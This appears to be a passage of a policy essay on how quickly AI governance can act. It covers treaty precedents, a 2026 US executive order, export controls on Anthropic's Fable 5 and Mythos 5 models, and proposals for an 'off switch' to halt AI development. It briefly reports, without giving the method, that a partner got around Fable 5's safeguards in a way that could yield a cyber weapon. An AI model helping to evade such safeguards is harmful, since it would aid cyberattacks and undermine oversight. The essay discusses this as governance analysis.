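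The landmine ban was faster partly because it went ahead without the countries that were hardest to convince, including the United States, Russia and China, which never joined. A treaty among willing states still reduces landmine injuries, because its members lay fewer mines. With superintelligence, a single leading power outside the treaty could cause the catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent because it covered the main producers. But chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI.

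### Famous cases are a biased sample

People remember the treaties that succeeded, but other efforts have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and some have not. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, moved to formal talks in 2017 and had no treaty by the end of 2025.

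Five of the eight successes in the table took less than seven and a half years. Adding the Baruch Plan, the test ban and the talks on autonomous weapons lowers the share to five of eleven. The true share is probably lower still, since many proposals fail before they reach a conference.

The foundation therefore needs to allow for failure as well as lateness. On Ord's forecast, a treaty that takes 12 years has a 50% chance of being in time. If only half of such efforts ever succeed, its overall chance falls to 25%, and it needs four times the benefit of a measure that is certain to work at once, rather than twice, to be worth as much. Fast measures also fail, so the size of this adjustment depends on how much more often slow ones do.

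There is also a bias in the other direction, because long struggles make better stories than quick agreements. Few people have heard of the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It required little of them and built on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

### Speed by executive order

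The US government acted far faster than any of these in June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed signing an executive order on AI in late May, then issued a nearly identical one on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". President Trump stated in the order that it did not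 authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the government compelled a company anyway. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to a few partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

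The two sides disagree about whether this was justified. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that weaker models, including a rival's, found the same flaws.

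Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, and Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations.

### What speed cost

Few people knew what the rules were. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that officials cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the officials.

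The voluntary framework is no clearer. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This uncertainty favours companies with good connections. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that a law firm was advising clients to approach the agencies early, because the order had no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

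Secrecy also weakened oversight. Commerce used a type of letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without the public comment that new regulations normally need. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, since selling access to software over the internet has not traditionally counted as exporting it. A challenger sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government later withheld key documents about the framework despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

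Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, in which he warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. The Center is progressive and has little reason to trust this president, but the free-market R Street Institute also objects, because it regards the Fable order as the mandatory approval that Trump had disclaimed.

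Measures that are adopted quickly can also end quickly. The export controls lasted 18 days. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models, lasted about 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A later president could also revoke the June order. Laws and treaties usually last longer, but they aren't permanent either. Five European countries gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they applied.

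Still, the June action had real effects. If Sacks's account is right, waiting months for public comment would have left a dangerous tool on sale. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a broad launch. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The main dispute is about process, and even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

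For existential risk, the measures' narrow scope is the bigger limitation. The June order assesses only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in some other way. The export controls restricted who could use two finished models, but they didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using those models to build the next ones.

### Two calls with a deadline

Campaigners have also tried to speed up governments and companies by naming a date. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including prominent AI researchers, but as Druzin and colleagues note, there was no pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced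 his own AI company that July.

The letter may still have helped to make extinction a respectable subject. Within six months, Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nobody can tell how much of that was due to the letter and how much to ChatGPT, which came out four months before the letter.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Charbel's think tank CeSIA was among the organisers. By early December 2026 there was no such agreement, and one looked unlikely by the deadline. In September, the UN's human rights chief was still pressing for red lines (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). The same month, Trump told the General Assembly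 that his country "totally rejects" the idea of a global system to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, the UN secretary-general asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). That timetable runs until nearly a year after the campaign's deadline, and the framework might not include any red lines.

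A short deadline can work. The red lines campaign gave governments 15 months, and Canada gave them only 14 when it invited them to Ottawa to sign a landmine treaty. But Canada made its offer after four years of campaigning, could host the negotiations itself, and was willing to go ahead without the great powers. The red lines campaign had no government to host negotiations, and it can't easily leave out the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

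### Policy windows

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described how such opportunities arise. He distinguished three mostly independent "streams": people come to see something as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and political events such as elections change what leaders are willing to do. When all three come together, a *policy window* opens, usually briefly, and people with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

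Chernobyl fits this description well. The accident was the problem, the agency's guidelines were the proposal, and governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted to be seen to act.

The events of 2026 fit it fairly well. Mythos made AI-assisted hacking an urgent problem. Officials adopted testing before release, an idea they and the companies already knew because Anthropic had been working with the government on such tests for nearly two years. Political will was limited. After industry leaders objected that a 90-day review would slow the United States down relative to China, the White House cut the review to 30 days. It also ruled out making the review mandatory.

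When officials wanted compulsion after all, they had no suitable law. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have given the June letter a firmer legal basis, but it was not yet law. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the government will keep using ill-suited emergency tools until Congress creates both a body that can evaluate models and a narrow power to act on its findings. Using that power would require written reasons, strict time limits and review by judges.

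The November 2026 midterm elections may have created another opportunity for AI legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). The news site Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though it doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

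Conner mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to set rules for the most advanced models and for restricting them. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In Kingdon's terms, the problem is recognised and proposals exist, but political will is only partly there.

Kingdon's idea of policy windows is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. People will say the window was open if Congress passes a law in 2027, and that political will was missing if it doesn't. The idea still supports Charbel's advice to have a draft ready before the next crisis, and rapid AI progress probably makes such crises more frequent.

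### Too early or too late

A draft prepared in advance may still be a bad one. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, it is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

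The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out a year and a half later. Legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. A law passed in 2021 would not have covered what became the most important kind of AI.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for acting early in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, because the justification for a strong measure can weaken over time even as the evidence for it improves. Closing borders against a pandemic does the most good before anyone knows much about the disease, and little once the disease is everywhere. A limit on copying a dangerous AI model would likewise do little once copies were widespread.

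Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing from the precautionary principle that international law already obliges states to act, because scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against irreversible harm. They admit that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed. The principle also gives little help in choosing between measures, since a badly designed rule can also do lasting harm.

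How easily people can correct a rule may matter more than how early they adopt it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule written now has a 40% chance of being right and one written in three years has an 80% chance, but there is only a 50% chance that it will still be possible to act by then. Waiting then succeeds 40% of the time, the same as acting now with a rule that nobody can change. If legislators act now and can rewrite a bad rule in three years, on the same odds as if they had waited, the chance of ending up with a good rule rises to 64%:

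0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64

The advantage disappears if a bad first attempt discredits the whole effort or creates an industry that fights any change.

The Montreal Protocol shows how to design a treaty that can be corrected later. Its first version required only that use of the main CFCs be halved by the late 1990s. As the science improved, governments tightened it twice in five years, requiring rich countries to phase them out almost completely by 1996. The treaty lets a large enough majority of members speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification.

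Kolt and colleagues found that officials can update some provisions of the EU AI Act through technical standards and a code of practice, but that the Act as a whole is harder to amend. Even so, the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Changing an existing law can be much faster than passing a new one, which matters both to people who want a law made stricter and to those who fear it will be weakened.

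Acting early doesn't make the politics easy, however. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan when it was the only country with the bomb, which should have been the best time to control it. Other countries didn't want to make the American lead permanent, and American leaders had little reason to give it up first. A treaty that froze AI development while one country was ahead could face the same objection.

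### Building the capacity to stop

Some preparation is useful whatever rule people eventually choose. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, governments could rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957. A 1985 convention committed governments to research and gave them a procedure for agreeing limits on chemicals later, though it set no limits itself. Two and a half years later, they used that procedure to agree the Montreal Protocol.

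Barnett and Scher propose something similar for AI. Their "Off Switch" would be the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand, built before anyone has decided to use them. They list many questions that would need answers first, including which computing power inspectors would have to monitor, how controls on specialised chips could enforce a halt, and what governments should do in the first days of an emergency.

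The argument for building the machinery in advance is that it may take longer to build than governments will have once they want to use it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will one day want to halt AI development and will then have one year to do it. If the machinery takes three years to build, they will fail unless they started at least two years before they wanted a halt. If it already exists, they can act within weeks. Preparing early would therefore make the difference to whether a halt was possible in that 20% of cases, and would be pointless in the rest.

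The events of June 2026 showed how much of this capacity is missing. The government could stop public access within hours only because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, and its letter had no force over a Chinese developer. To halt development, officials would also need to know where large training runs were taking place. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents the government's new tests as groundwork for a compulsory system, because they could establish when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Being able to establish this would be one part of an off switch, at least for hacking.

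Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop. Opponents may disagree, because Barnett and Scher openly favour an eventual halt, perhaps for decades, and building the means to halt makes a halt more likely. Barnett and Scher also concede that their plan would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Whoever controls the means to halt could abuse it, as Conner fears the president might abuse the present system.

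Tracking large groups of chips, testing ways to inspect them and writing emergency plans carry much less of that danger, because they would give nobody new power to shut down a company. A foundation could pay for much of the research now. The legal power to order a halt is the part most open to abuse. Limits like those proposed in War on the Rocks would reduce that danger, but Congress would need time to debate them and is unlikely to have it once an emergency has begun.
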